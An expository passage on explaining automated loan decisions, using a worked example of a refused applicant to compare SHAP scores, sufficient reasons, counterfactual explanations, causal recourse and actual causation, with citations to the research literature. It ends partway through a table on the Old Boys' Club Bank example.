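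The conflict can remain even when the outputs match, since the functions of four inputs already had yes/no outputs. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why. It shows that for a yes/no decision, the term v(S) in Shapley's formula is the probability that the facts in S are enough for the decision. An input's Shapley value is then the average amount it adds to that probability. Ana's landline adds nothing once her income and savings are fixed, but it can add a lot when they are not. If Ben is the only reference case, savings and the landline each get half the responsibility for her refusal, because changing either one in his application would have been enough to get it refused. Marques-Silva and Huang are right that nobody should read influence scores as a list of what guaranteed the result, but they go too far in calling the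 scores fundamentally flawed, since the scores can still be correct about a difference between cases.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a repair that keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the facts in S are sufficient and 0 if they aren't, which guarantees that irrelevant inputs get zero. Ana's income and savings would then score 0.5 each and her landline 0. She would get the same scores with an income of 12, which would leave her 40 points short, so the repaired scores don't measure distance from the threshold. On eleven datasets, the team measured how far the repaired and original rankings overlapped at the top, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, which is accurate for the handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.0, but not for a small decision tree for iris flowers, where it was 0.84.

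### Searching for the rule

Each step in finding Ana's sufficient reason checked whether any case with the remaining facts would get a different decision. This is easy with her formula, because we only need to try the most favourable value of each fact that varies. According to Létoffé and colleagues, fast algorithms for finding one reason exist for several families of models, including decision trees and linear models. For others, such as random forests, researchers have to translate the model into logical constraints and give them to a *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying all the constraints, which can take a very long time.

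Finding every reason is harder still. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, from 8 for three inputs to over a million for twenty. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that even deciding whether a single input is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple kinds of classifier, so the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst cases. For image classifiers, Chockler and Halpern consider exhaustive search infeasible on all but very small images, though they expect approximations to come close for most inputs.

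One shortcut is to look for exceptions only in a sample of cases. The program that computes the repaired scores can do this for complex models. It took an average of 49 seconds per image on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, compared with 281 for SHAP. But "sufficient" then means only that the sample contained no exception. If nobody in the lender's sample with an income of 40 had got a loan, Ana's income would look like a complete reason for refusing her.

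Anchors are rules that can have exceptions. The user chooses a minimum *precision*, the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions that get the same decision as the person. Among the rules that reach that minimum, the algorithm looks for the one with the greatest *coverage*, the share of all cases that meet the conditions. Watson and colleagues add a measure of necessity, which for a refusal is the share of all refusals that the rule covers.

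Suppose 1,000 people apply to Ana's lender and it approves half of them. The averages given for the loan model then imply that the lender refuses 400 of the 600 applicants without a landline. Suppose also that 150 applicants have an income of 40 or less and savings of 4 or less.

| Rule for refusal | Precision | Coverage | Share of refusals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at most 40 and savings at most 4 | 100% | 15% | 30% |
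| No landline | 67% | 60% | 80% |

If a user requires 95% precision, only the upper rule qualifies. At 65% both qualify, and the algorithm will choose the landline rule because it has greater coverage, although a landline would not have saved Ana. The algorithm also estimates precision on artificial cases, made by keeping the rule's conditions fixed and varying the other inputs, so the figure may not hold among real applicants. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, warns that most methods for selecting a set of important inputs don't guarantee correctness. Anchors also returns only one rule when several might hold. Watson and colleagues' procedure lists every minimal rule that reaches the chosen precision, but they put completeness before speed and recommend it only for a moderate number of inputs.

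A *surrogate* is a simple model, often a short decision tree, that an analyst trains to copy the decisions of a complicated one. Its *fidelity* is the share of cases in which the two models' decisions match. For the same 1,000 applicants, the surrogate "approve people with a landline and refuse the rest" matches the lender on 300 approvals and 400 refusals, so its fidelity is 70%. It correctly predicts Ana's refusal but gives the wrong reason for it. Fidelity also needs to be compared with a baseline, because a surrogate that refused everyone would reach 50% here, and 90% at a lender that turned down nine applicants in ten.

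Anchors and surrogates only require running the model, so they can be used on models far too large for exact search, provided the lender can run the model enough times. A large number of inputs is often the bigger obstacle. A two-condition rule may nearly always hold for a loan form, but a photograph has thousands of pixels, and a short rule about a few of them is unlikely to determine how the model classifies it.

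### When the rule lies outside the model

All of these methods explain a model, but the model may not have made the decision. Suppose the lender first rejects everyone who lives outside the region it serves. An applicant's address alone is then a sufficient reason for her refusal, and her score plays no part. An analyst who ran SHAP on her file would still get three correctly calculated influence scores, but they would have no connection to her refusal. To avoid this, κ in the definition has to stand for the whole procedure, from the first eligibility filter to the final letter.

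People are part of that procedure too. A loan officer may approve someone with 55 points because she has just started a better-paid job. Her form doesn't determine that decision, and the only explanation is in the officer's note, if there is one. The lender should log the model's result separately from the final result, because otherwise it can't later tell an override from a fault in the program.

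The threshold may vary over time or between applicants. Suppose it was 55 until March. Ana's score of 48 would have failed then too, but a landline would have raised it to 58 and got her the loan, so her sufficient reason would have contained all three facts. The same application and score would therefore have needed a different explanation. Some lenders might also require 60 points from new customers and 55 from existing ones. Nobody could discover this from the formula, which scores both groups the same way. If the thresholds differed for men and women, the procedure could be unlawful even though the formula doesn't use sex.

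Asking why the threshold is 60 leads away from Ana altogether. Suppose the lender earns 100 on a loan that is repaid and loses 900 on one that isn't. If p is the probability of repayment, it can expect to make

100 × p − 900 × (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 0.9. If nine in ten past borrowers with about 60 points repaid, and people with fewer points repaid less often, 60 is the break-even score. A government guarantee that cut the loss to 400 would lower the required probability to 0.8, and applicants with lower scores would become profitable. The explanation of the threshold is therefore a matter of costs and of how much risk somebody at the lender decided to accept. Ana can't contest that decision unless the lender says who made it and on what grounds.

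Sometimes nobody chose the threshold score. If the lender has money for 500 loans and gives them to the 500 highest scorers, the threshold is the lowest score among those 500. Ana's facts alone may then not guarantee a particular decision, because it also depends on who else applied that month.

### Declaring the rule and testing it

A declared rule should include its scope (which product, which applicants, which dates), its known exceptions and how often it fails. A lender may not know the last two until it checks the rule against its records. Suppose it starts with "we approve at 60 or more and refuse below that", tests this rule on its last 10,000 logged decisions, and finds 120 that don't match. Officers had recorded an override in 70 of them. Another 30 date from before March, when the threshold was 55. Nobody can explain the other 20. The lender can now declare a threshold of 55 before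 March and 60 since, with overrides in 0.7% of decisions and unexplained exceptions in 0.2%. It should still read the 20 files, because if they all come from one branch, the staff there may be following an unwritten rule.

A replay has to use the inputs and model version in force on the day of each decision, or it will produce false disagreements. It also misses anyone whom a filter turned away before the lender opened a log entry. Few real applicants score close to the threshold, so testers have to make up cases there. For an applicant with savings of 4 and no landline, the program should refuse an income of 51.9 and approve an income of 52. This pair would expose a program that rounds 59.9 up to 60, or one that requires more than 60 points when the rule says at least 60. Testers should also reach 60 in other ways, such as with an income of 40 and savings of 10, or an income of 42, savings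 of 4 and a landline. If the program refuses any of these, the declared rule is incomplete.

Ana's sufficient reason takes four runs to verify. The first two keep her income at 40 and her savings at 4, one with a landline and one without. Both should end in refusal, and together they cover every possibility. The third run raises her income to 52, and the fourth instead raises her savings to 10. Both should end in approval, which shows that neither fact could be left out of the reason.

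Sampling can't provide this kind of proof for a rule. If n randomly drawn cases meet the rule's conditions and none is an exception, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate of exceptions below 3/n with 95% confidence. Claiming a rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an exception, and the claim applies only to applicants like those sampled.

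## Finding what change would alter the result

Ana's sufficient reason, an income of 40 and savings of 4, means that she can't get the loan unless at least one of those figures changes. To learn how large the change must be, or whether a landline would help, she needs a counterfactual. The lender would approve many changed applications, but one with an income of 500 is no use to her, so the usual aim is to find the approved application closest to her own.

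### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions this way, partly because a company can do it without describing how its model works inside. They keep the model fixed and look for the changed case x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

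Here x is the person's real case, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed case, y′ is the score she wants, and d measures the distance between the two cases. The squared term penalises scores far from y′, and d penalises large changes to the case. The number λ sets the balance between these penalties, and the search raises it step by step until the score is close enough to y′.

Suppose only Ana's savings may change, the target is 60, and d is the number of thousands added. With λ at 1/8, the best answer is savings of 9, which score 58. With λ at 1 it is 9.875, which scores 59.75, and with λ at 10 it is 9.9875, which scores 59.975. The score approaches 60 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the lender would refuse all three applications. Whoever runs the search therefore has to aim slightly above the threshold, or round the answer up, and then run the result through the model.

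Ana's formula is simple enough to solve by hand. An income of 52 or savings of 10 would get her the loan. So would a landline with savings of 5, because her application would then be identical to Ben's. A landline alone would leave her at 58.

### What counts as near

Which of those three is nearest depends on the distance measure. We could count the inputs that change, or add up the changes in the raw figures (in thousands, with a landline counting as 1). Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median distance between people's values and the middle value. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Suppose the MAD is 12 for income and 2 for savings.

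| Change | Inputs changed | Sum of raw changes | Sum of changes divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to 52 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Savings to 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Landline, and savings to 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Counting inputs gives a tie between income and savings. The landline with a little saving ranks first on the raw figures, and income ranks first on the MAD version. The MAD formula fails for the landline because six in ten applicants have none, so the median distance from the middle value, which the formula divides by, is zero. Someone therefore has to choose a weight for the landline. The table uses 1, but with 0.4 the landline route would have come first.

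Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade for each student. For a student with a college average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave an exam score of 20.6 and a college average of 8.4, although American college averages normally stop at about 4. The MAD distance left the college average alone and raised the exam score to 34.9. Squaring favours many small changes over one large one, whereas adding up absolute changes, as the MAD distance does, tends to leave most inputs untouched, which makes the answer easier to follow.

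No measure is right for everyone. If Ana's employer never gives large rises, an income of 52 is harder for her to reach than any table based on other applicants would show. The lender could ask her how hard it would be.

### Why an influence score can't stand in

Ana's notice named income and the landline, but the lender would still refuse her if she only raised her income to the average or only installed a landline. She would get the loan if she did both. Savings alone would also get her the loan, but the notice didn't mention them.

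Other applicants may be refused even if they fix the problem given as the reason. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a man whose bank refuses him and blames his short employment contract, when the system would have refused him anyway because of his ethnicity. The stated reason is real, but he would still be refused with a longer contract. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls such notices "reasons without recourse" and finds that lenders can produce them by listing the inputs with the largest SHAP values. It proposes scoring each input by how likely the person is to be approved if she changes that input alone. If Ana could raise her income by 1 to 10 thousand, none of the ten whole-thousand steps would be enough, so income would score zero. If she could raise her savings to anything from 5 to 12, three of the eight steps would work.

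With Ana's formula, someone who knows the averages can at least work back from an influence score to the effect of a change. Her −2 for savings, divided by the 1 thousand by which she falls below average, gives 2 points per thousand. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that nothing like this is possible in general once models become moderately complicated. Their theorem covers every method that meets two conditions:

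- *completeness*: the influence scores add up to the difference between the person's output and the average output of the reference group;
- *linearity*: if the model merely adds up separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet them. The theorem treats the reader of the scores as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. She has two possibilities in mind, for instance that more savings would raise her score or that they would lower it, and has to choose between them after seeing only the influence scores. Her *specificity* is the probability that she keeps to the first possibility when it is true, and her *sensitivity* is the probability that she switches to the second when that is true. Both are measured on the model that is hardest for her. Then, whatever rule she uses to read the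 scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and always answering "raise" achieves 1 and 0. No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than these two strategies.

To see why, suppose the lender in the loan example compares Ana's savings of 4 with those of two reference applicants, one with no savings and one with 10. Under the usual formula, savings contribute 0 points for one, 20 for the other and 8 for Ana, so her influence score is 8 − 10 = −2. Now suppose the points for savings instead fall from 8 to 4 as savings go from 4 to 6, then climb to 20 at 10. Her influence score is still −2, because the calculation uses only the points at 0, 4 and 10, but saving another thousand would now reduce her points. If the model instead changes only far from Ana's level of savings, so that savings of 10 earn 40 points, her influence score drops to −12,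 although nothing has changed for anyone with savings close to hers.

The theorem applies to families of models flexible enough to contain bends like these, including neural networks. But it describes the worst case, and the influence scores might be more reliable for a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and shellfish) and three of them sets of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases. For each case, they moved one input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to see whether raising it raised the output, then checked how well the influence scores predicted this. In another task, they checked how well the scores showed whether the output was sensitive to the input at all.

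SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

This is less damaging to SHAP than it sounds, because the experiments mainly show the mistake of reading a score as a forecast. Ana's score of −2 for savings compares her with other people and doesn't predict what another thousand in savings would do. The tasks were also easier than Ana's, because they required only a direction and she needs an amount.

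Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a direct remedy, which is to run the model on changed cases and look. They work out how many runs this takes for the question of whether an input matters at all. Let δ be the length of the range to search, ε the smallest change in output worth finding, and L the fastest rate at which the output can change. With n runs at random points, the chance of finding an effect that exists is at least

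1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. The reasoning is that an output which can't change faster than L has to stay away from its starting value over a whole stretch of the range if it gets as far as ε. If that stretch is a tenth of the range, 22 runs will hit it with 90% probability. The cost rises steeply when several inputs may change together. In their example with ten pixels, it takes about 20,000 runs. A lender can easily afford that for one refusal, but hardly for every pixel of a photograph.

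### What the person takes for granted

A counterfactual is a single point, and nobody can change their circumstances to match it exactly. Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions people make when they read a counterfactual, and express each as a condition on the model. Let x′ be the counterfactual and t the threshold.

- *More is also enough.* Increasing the input further, by any amount, keeps the score at t or above.
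- *Small other changes do no harm.* There is a box around x′, with some room on both sides of every input, in which every case scores at least t.
- *Similar people get the same advice.* There is a box around the person's real case in which everyone is refused and the same change would get each of them approved.

Ana's savings of 10 meet the first condition but fail the other two. They bring her score to exactly 60, so she would be refused if her income fell by a hundred, and a neighbour who earned a hundred less would need more than Ana's extra 6 thousand in savings. This always happens with the nearest counterfactual of any model whose score changes smoothly, because the nearest approved case lies on the threshold. With savings of 11 she would score 62, and she would pass with any income above 39 and savings above 10.5.

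In 2026, Günther and colleagues proved theorems about what a counterfactual reveals about the model. They call an explanation *informative* if knowing it makes the set of functions that might be the model less able to fit random labels. If the model is known only to be continuous, a counterfactual that meets neither box condition is uninformative. A continuous function can pass through any finite list of points, so fixing its value at one more point leaves it free to do anything elsewhere. Adding "more is also enough" doesn't help, because it fixes the model only along a line, and a random applicant has zero chance of falling exactly on that line. Either box condition alone makes the counterfactual informative, because real applicants can fall inside a box.

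The result has two limits. The box may be too small for anyone to use, as the paper acknowledges, so a provider has to report its size. Someone who already knows more about the model also learns more from a single point. If Ana knew that the lender added up weighted inputs, she could work out from "savings of 10" that each extra thousand covers a sixth of her shortfall.

In their card for the German loan applicant, based on the South German Credit dataset, the boxes come from a decision tree, which divides the space of applicants and gives everyone in a box the same decision. Her changed application falls in an approved box, and that box shows what else she may alter. To find who else can use the advice, Günther and colleagues take her current box and keep the part from which the same change would lead to the approved box. That part contains applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking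 account and savings below 100 marks.

A decision tree trained on Californian census data shows that going further than a suggested change can undo its effect. The tree predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week, and a higher one if that person gets a master's degree and works 32 hours. The higher prediction still holds if they work more than 32 hours, but not if they get a doctorate, a possibility hardly anyone would think to check.

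### Too many answers

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, counted how many counterfactuals tie for nearest, measuring distance by the number of inputs changed, for 3,755 predictions by models that combine many decision trees. The count was unfinished after five minutes for 428 predictions. For the rest, it ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. A lender that sends one of several tied counterfactuals has chosen among them, and could choose the one that suits its own interests.

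An early remedy was to send several alternatives. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, describes methods that search for a varied set and judge it by how many of its members change the decision, how close they are to the original case, and how much they differ from one another. Ana could then choose between an income of 52 and savings of 10, depending on which suits her. With forty inputs, though, the set can become a long list of unexplained alternatives.

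Ignatiev and colleagues instead give one change and sort the other inputs into those that must stay the same and those that don't matter. For Ana, their method could return "raise savings to 10 and keep income at 40; the landline makes no difference". It first finds a smallest set of inputs whose change can reverse the decision, then tests the remaining inputs one at a time to see which are free to vary without affecting the new result. On the tree models, answers typically changed one input and left an average of 58% of all inputs free. On neural networks, only about 22% were free, and in 12% of cases none were, so the answer was again a single point.

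Their method would never suggest a landline with savings of 5, because savings alone can reverse the decision and adding the landline makes the set of changes larger than necessary. Yet Ana might find a telephone and one thousand pounds far easier to manage than six thousand pounds. An explanation that changes few inputs is short, but not necessarily easy to act on.

### Changes nobody can make

For the two black students in the law school example, every distance measure that Wachter and colleagues tried produced a counterfactual that changed the student's race to white, which is absurd as advice. The usual remedy is to hold such inputs constant during the search and rule out impossible combinations, and the 2020 survey describes methods that accept such constraints. The constraints can also be built into the model's training, as *Counterfactual Training* (2026) does with the aim of making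 the model's counterfactuals realistic and within people's power to achieve.

If a lender excludes race from the search, the search can't reveal that race matters. Wachter and colleagues point out that a nearest counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on it. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race played no part, because it shows only some of the things the decision depends on. The lender should therefore run one search restricted to things Ana can change, for her, and an unrestricted one for an auditor. Without the unrestricted search, the bank in McDonnell's example could go on recommending longer contracts for years.

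Sometimes the restricted search will find nothing. If Ana could not save more than 8 thousand, could not expect a pay rise and lived where no company installs landlines, no change she could make would bring approval. The lender should tell her that, because otherwise she may spend years on changes that won't get her approved. Possible changes can also affect one another. For example, paying for the landline would reduce her savings, and a search that changes each input separately will miss this.

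### Advice that lapses

The lender may replace its model before Ana has saved the six thousand. *ReasonX* (2026) simulates such a replacement by splitting a census dataset in half and training a small decision tree on each half with the same settings. Some of the rules for changing the result under the first tree did not fully hold under the second, even though the data came from one source.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it, as *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) explains. Suppose the lender tells thousands of refused applicants to get a landline, and they do, without becoming any more likely to repay. When the lender retrains on the new records, landlines predict repayment less well and the bonus for having one falls, say from 10 points to 4. Ana, who now has a landline and savings of 5 thousand, scores 54 and is refused even though she followed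 the advice. She would still pass if she had saved 10 thousand instead. In the paper's tests, counterfactual explanations often failed this way because they recommended changing inputs that don't cause the outcome.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender either freeze the model for Ana, so that the old rules apply to her next application, or promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) proposes a weaker remedy, repairing the earlier advice each time the model changes instead of generating new advice. With the bonus at 4, a repair would raise Ana's savings target from 5 to 8.

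A repair is better than silence, but it still changes her target after she has started working toward it. She can plan only if the lender freezes the model or promises to honor the original target for a set period. Either way, the lender may have to lend to people whom its newer model rates as poor risks, so it will want to keep the period short. If it won't commit to any period, it should describe the counterfactual as a fact about last month's decision and not call it advice.

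### Declaring the answer and testing it

The record of the question already lists which inputs may change and which stay fixed. For a counterfactual, the lender should add how it measured distance, how much margin there is, and how long the answer holds. The margin depends on the use. Savings of 10 is the right figure for explaining why Ana was refused. For planning, the lender might write:

> We will approve a new application until 31 December 2027 if your savings are at least 11,000 and your income is at least 38,000. You do not need a landline.

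This can be tested by submitting changed applications to the live system.

| Income | Savings | Landline | Score | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | no | 62 | Approve |
| 38 | 11 | no | 60 | Approve |
| 38 | 11 | yes | 70 | Approve |
| 38 | 50 | no | 138 | Approve |
| 37.9 | 11 | no | 59.9 | Refuse |

The second row is the worst case the promise allows. Under Ana's formula, more of anything only helps, so checking that row is enough to test the promise. The last row shows that the lender couldn't have promised more on income. With a nonlinear model, the worst case may lie anywhere inside the stated limits, so the lender must either run the model many times or use a solver that checks the whole region.

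Resubmission matters even when the software reports success. Ignatiev and colleagues put every result from three popular search methods back through the model. A library version of Wachter's method produced no confirmed counterfactual for 8% of the predictions by tree models and 11% of those by neural networks. When it did succeed, it changed about 20 inputs on average, where their own method changed two. (The comparison is harsh, since the library version aimed for complete certainty of the new result and did not use the MAD weights.)

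Resubmitting one case with the change shows that the change works. To support the claim that it is the nearest change that works, the lender has to search for a closer approved case and fail to find one. Before using a retrained model, the lender should also run the application described in each unexpired promise through it, and contact the people whose promised application the new model would refuse.

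## Establishing whether a factor is a cause or only a predictor

The lender would approve Ana if she got a landline and saved another thousand. Whether she would then be more likely to repay is a separate matter, and no amount of running the model will settle it. Someone who says that a landline "matters" may mean any of these:

- *It changes the score.* Ana scores 48 without a landline and 58 with one, so this is true of the lender's model.
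- *It predicts repayment.* In the lender's records, 90 of 100 past borrowers with a landline repaid, against 80 of 100 without one, so this is true too.
- *It affects repayment.* This would mean that giving people landlines makes more of them repay. Suppose it is false, and that landlines only reflect a settled address, which is what really helps people repay.

A factor can affect repayment without affecting the score. For example, a course in household budgeting might make borrowers repay more often but have no effect on the score, because the formula has no term for it.

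### Seeing a landline and installing one

A *causal graph* is a drawing with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. Here, arrows run from settled address to both landline and repayment, but none runs between landline and repayment. An intervention sets a factor from outside, which in the graph means deleting every arrow that points to that factor. If the lender installed landlines for all its borrowers, having one would no longer depend on a settled address, so it would no longer help predict repayment.

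Suppose the lender had also recorded which of the 200 borrowers had a settled address.

| Repaid | Settled address | No settled address | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landline | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90 of 100 |
| No landline | 38 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 80 of 100 |

Among settled people, 95% repaid with or without a landline. Among the rest, 70% did, again with or without one. Landline owners did better overall only because more of them were settled. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(landline) for the intervention, to distinguish it from merely observing that someone has a landline. Since 120 of the 200 borrowers are settled,

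P(repays | do(landline)) = 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.85

The result for do(no landline) is also 0.85, although the observed rates are 0.90 and 0.80.

This calculation relies on the graph as much as on the records. Suppose the arrow between address and landline ran the other way, because people who have paid for a line are reluctant to move. Installing lines for everyone would then raise the settled share to 80%, and 90% would repay, against 80% if nobody had a line. The table would look the same. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, counts this among the main obstacles to causal explanation, because even with unlimited data, methods that infer a graph from records often find several that fit equally well. There may also be an unrecorded common cause, such as age.

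The lender could avoid guessing at the graph by running an experiment in which it pays for landlines for a randomly chosen half of its new borrowers. It would need about 200 borrowers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in repayment at the usual 5% significance level, and about 5,000 in each half for a two-point difference.

Drawing lots also avoids a distortion in the lender's records, which cover only people it approved. Borrowers without a landline had to earn all 60 points from income and savings, while landline owners needed only 50. If income and savings help people repay, landlines will look like a weaker predictor of repayment in the records than they are among all applicants.

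### Knock-on effects

One counterfactual for Ana was an income of 52 with savings still at 4, which assumes she saves none of the extra 12 thousand. If each extra thousand of income instead adds 0.25 thousand to her savings, it raises her score by 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 points, so she needs only 8 thousand more. At an income of 48 her savings reach 6, and she scores 48 + 12 = 60. The effect runs only from income to savings, so saving more won't raise her pay. If she relies on savings alone, she still needs to bring them to 10.

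Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, base their method on this idea. They look for the cheapest set of interventions that brings approval once all the consequences have worked through. The method needs a *structural causal model*, which adds to the graph an equation for how each factor depends on the factors with arrows into it. When Ana changes something, each factor downstream moves by as much as its equation implies:

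new savings = old savings + 0.25 × (new income − old income) = 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6

Whatever else explains why she has 4 and not some other amount stays as it was.

Ignoring knock-on effects can make advice ineffective as well as needlessly demanding. In the researchers' example, a farming team is told to move its rice to higher ground, but the land gets about 1°C colder for every 100 metres of elevation, which may cancel the benefit. Likewise, paying 500 for installation would leave Ana at 59 on the landline route.

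The advice must also specify the kind of change. Suppose Ana's pay rises by 4 thousand and an aunt gives her 3 thousand. If she keeps saving as before, her savings grow from 4 thousand to 8 thousand, with 1 thousand coming from the extra pay and 3 thousand from the gift, and she scores 60. If the lender had told her to "bring savings to 7", she could count the thousand from her pay towards that target and would score only 58. Karimi and his co-authors call the gift an additive intervention because it leaves the link between income and savings in place, whereas setting savings to a fixed figure cuts that link. They also separate factors a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score.

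The method was tested on German credit data with four inputs: sex, age, amount borrowed and length of the loan. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, ordinary counterfactual advice was to wait six years. The method instead advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which in its causal model would also shorten the loan by two months. Across 50 people refused loans, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree.

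Nobody acted on this advice. Karimi and colleagues fitted the equations by linear regression and calculated the effort within the resulting causal model, where they had already proved that their advice can't require more effort than the alternative. The percentages therefore show how much effort the advice would save if the causal model is right. That effort is directed at winning approval, and the method doesn't require the borrower to become a better risk.

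### Approval without improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines the difference causally. A person *improves* if their response to the model makes the real outcome better, and *games* the model if their response changes only the prediction. If Ana gets a landline to gain 10 points, she is gaming the formula, even if the lender advised her to get it.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. The model uses symptoms, so someone could get in by taking cough drops, which do nothing about an infection. Knowing how the inputs affect one another doesn't prevent such advice. The search also has to include the outcome. They therefore look for the cheapest action a that meets

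γ(a) = P(good outcome after a | do(a), the person's facts now) ≥ a chosen target

They compared this method with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse of Karimi's kind on four simulated datasets, running each ten times with 200 people. In the three datasets where gaming was easy, both of the other methods produced improvement rates close to zero. One dataset concerned an employer who predicts programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The other methods recommended only touching up the applicant's GitHub profile, for instance by recording more changes to their code, while the new method recommended getting a degree or more experience.

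Gaming advice also often failed to get people accepted by new models trained on the same data with similar accuracy. Even in the dataset where every input was a real cause, the original model accepted everyone who followed ordinary counterfactual advice, but refitted models accepted only about 60% of them, and 41% improved. Refitting had almost no effect on advice aimed at improvement.

All this assumed correct causal knowledge, which the researchers had because they wrote the simulations. Advice for one individual requires the full structural causal model. Weaker advice, about people who resemble that individual, requires only the causal graph and the assumption that it omits no common cause. König and colleagues acknowledge that neither the model nor the graph is readily available in practice.

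They also prove a link from improvement to acceptance. Suppose the model's output is an accurate probability even after people have acted, and it accepts anyone above t. The chance of acceptance is then at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, the guarantee is 90%. But lenders may need a much higher t. The break-even probability in the earlier example of a lender's costs was 0.9, and setting t to that value lowers the guarantee for the same person to 50%.

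Ana wants a loan, and gaming usually takes less effort, so she may reasonably not care about any of this. But recommending gaming forces the lender either to honour the advice, which König and his co-authors call "a binding commitment to misclassification", or to withdraw it after she has spent her money. They think gaming is sometimes acceptable, because some models do things they shouldn't. They also think someone who wants to contest a decision should see the factors that only predict, including those she can't act on, such as her country of origin.

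One could instead change the model so that gaming it no longer works. König and colleagues decided against this because inputs that are easy to game can be very good predictors, and giving them less weight makes the model less accurate. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) design the model and the advice together. In each round, the lender advises people, they act, and the lender retrains the model on the results. Some actions make people more likely to repay, while others, such as opening dummy credit card accounts, only raise their score.

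Retraining a model as people respond to its advice provably leads to a model that further retraining doesn't change, as long as people don't respond too strongly. On credit data, models that took causal effects into account gave people less reason to game them. The proof covers linear models and a particular form of cost function. The lender must also already know how each action affects every input and repayment itself.

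### The Old Boys' Club Bank

The causal questions so far have been general, such as whether landlines make people repay. Someone can also ask what caused a particular decision. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks applicants' credit only if they are men and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit, without checking it, so the natural answer is that it rejected her because she is a woman.

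The usual test for a cause is whether the result would have been different *but for* that factor. Suppose a bank refuses Alice because she is a woman and never checks her credit, which is bad. If she were a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her. If her credit were good, it would still have refused her as a woman. The test therefore identifies neither factor as a cause. Testing the two factors together identifies the pair, but not which one the bank acted on.

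SHAP can't distinguish them either. The bank approves only men with good credit, and that rule treats the two inputs alike. If half the applicants are men and half of each sex have good credit, the average approval rate is 0.25, and SHAP assigns half of Alice's shortfall, 0.125, to each input. A bank that checked credit first, and gender only if the credit was good, would make the same decisions, but it would have refused Alice for her credit. Someone would have to know the order of the steps to tell which bank she had dealt with, because running the program on altered applications would give the same results for both.

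The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of an *actual cause* uses that knowledge. It allows an analyst to change the suspected cause while holding other facts at their actual values. Alice did not fail a credit check, because she never had one. If the analyst keeps that fact fixed and changes Alice to a man, the bank grants the loan. If the analyst instead changes her credit to good, the bank still refuses her, whichever other facts stay fixed, so only her gender was an actual cause.

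Tracing what happened leads to the same answer. Alice's credit could have influenced the decision only through a failed check, which never took place. A sceptic could object that the earlier argument imagines someone who can't exist, a man with bad credit who did not fail this bank's check, but this one needs no imaginary applicants. The but-for test is still right about what Alice would have needed to get a loan, which is for both facts to be different.

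Halpern's definition says only whether a factor is a cause, and checking it means searching a huge number of combinations of facts to hold fixed. Urbaniak and his co-authors replace the search with an average, which they call *probabilistic causal impact*. Each run picks gender, credit or both, and holds the record of the failed check fixed half the time. The run then tests whether the bank would still refuse Alice with her actual facts, and whether it would approve her with the picked facts changed. A factor's score is the probability that it is picked and both conditions hold.

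They apply this to a less rigid bank, which checks 20% of women and skips 10% of men. It still rejects anyone it doesn't check, but it accepts 5% of the men who fail and rejects 10% of the women who pass. It also rejected Bob, a man with bad credit. In the table, a positive SHAP value means that the factor counted towards rejection.

| | SHAP | Causal impact, record never fixed | Causal impact, record fixed half the time |
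|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, gender | 0.107 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
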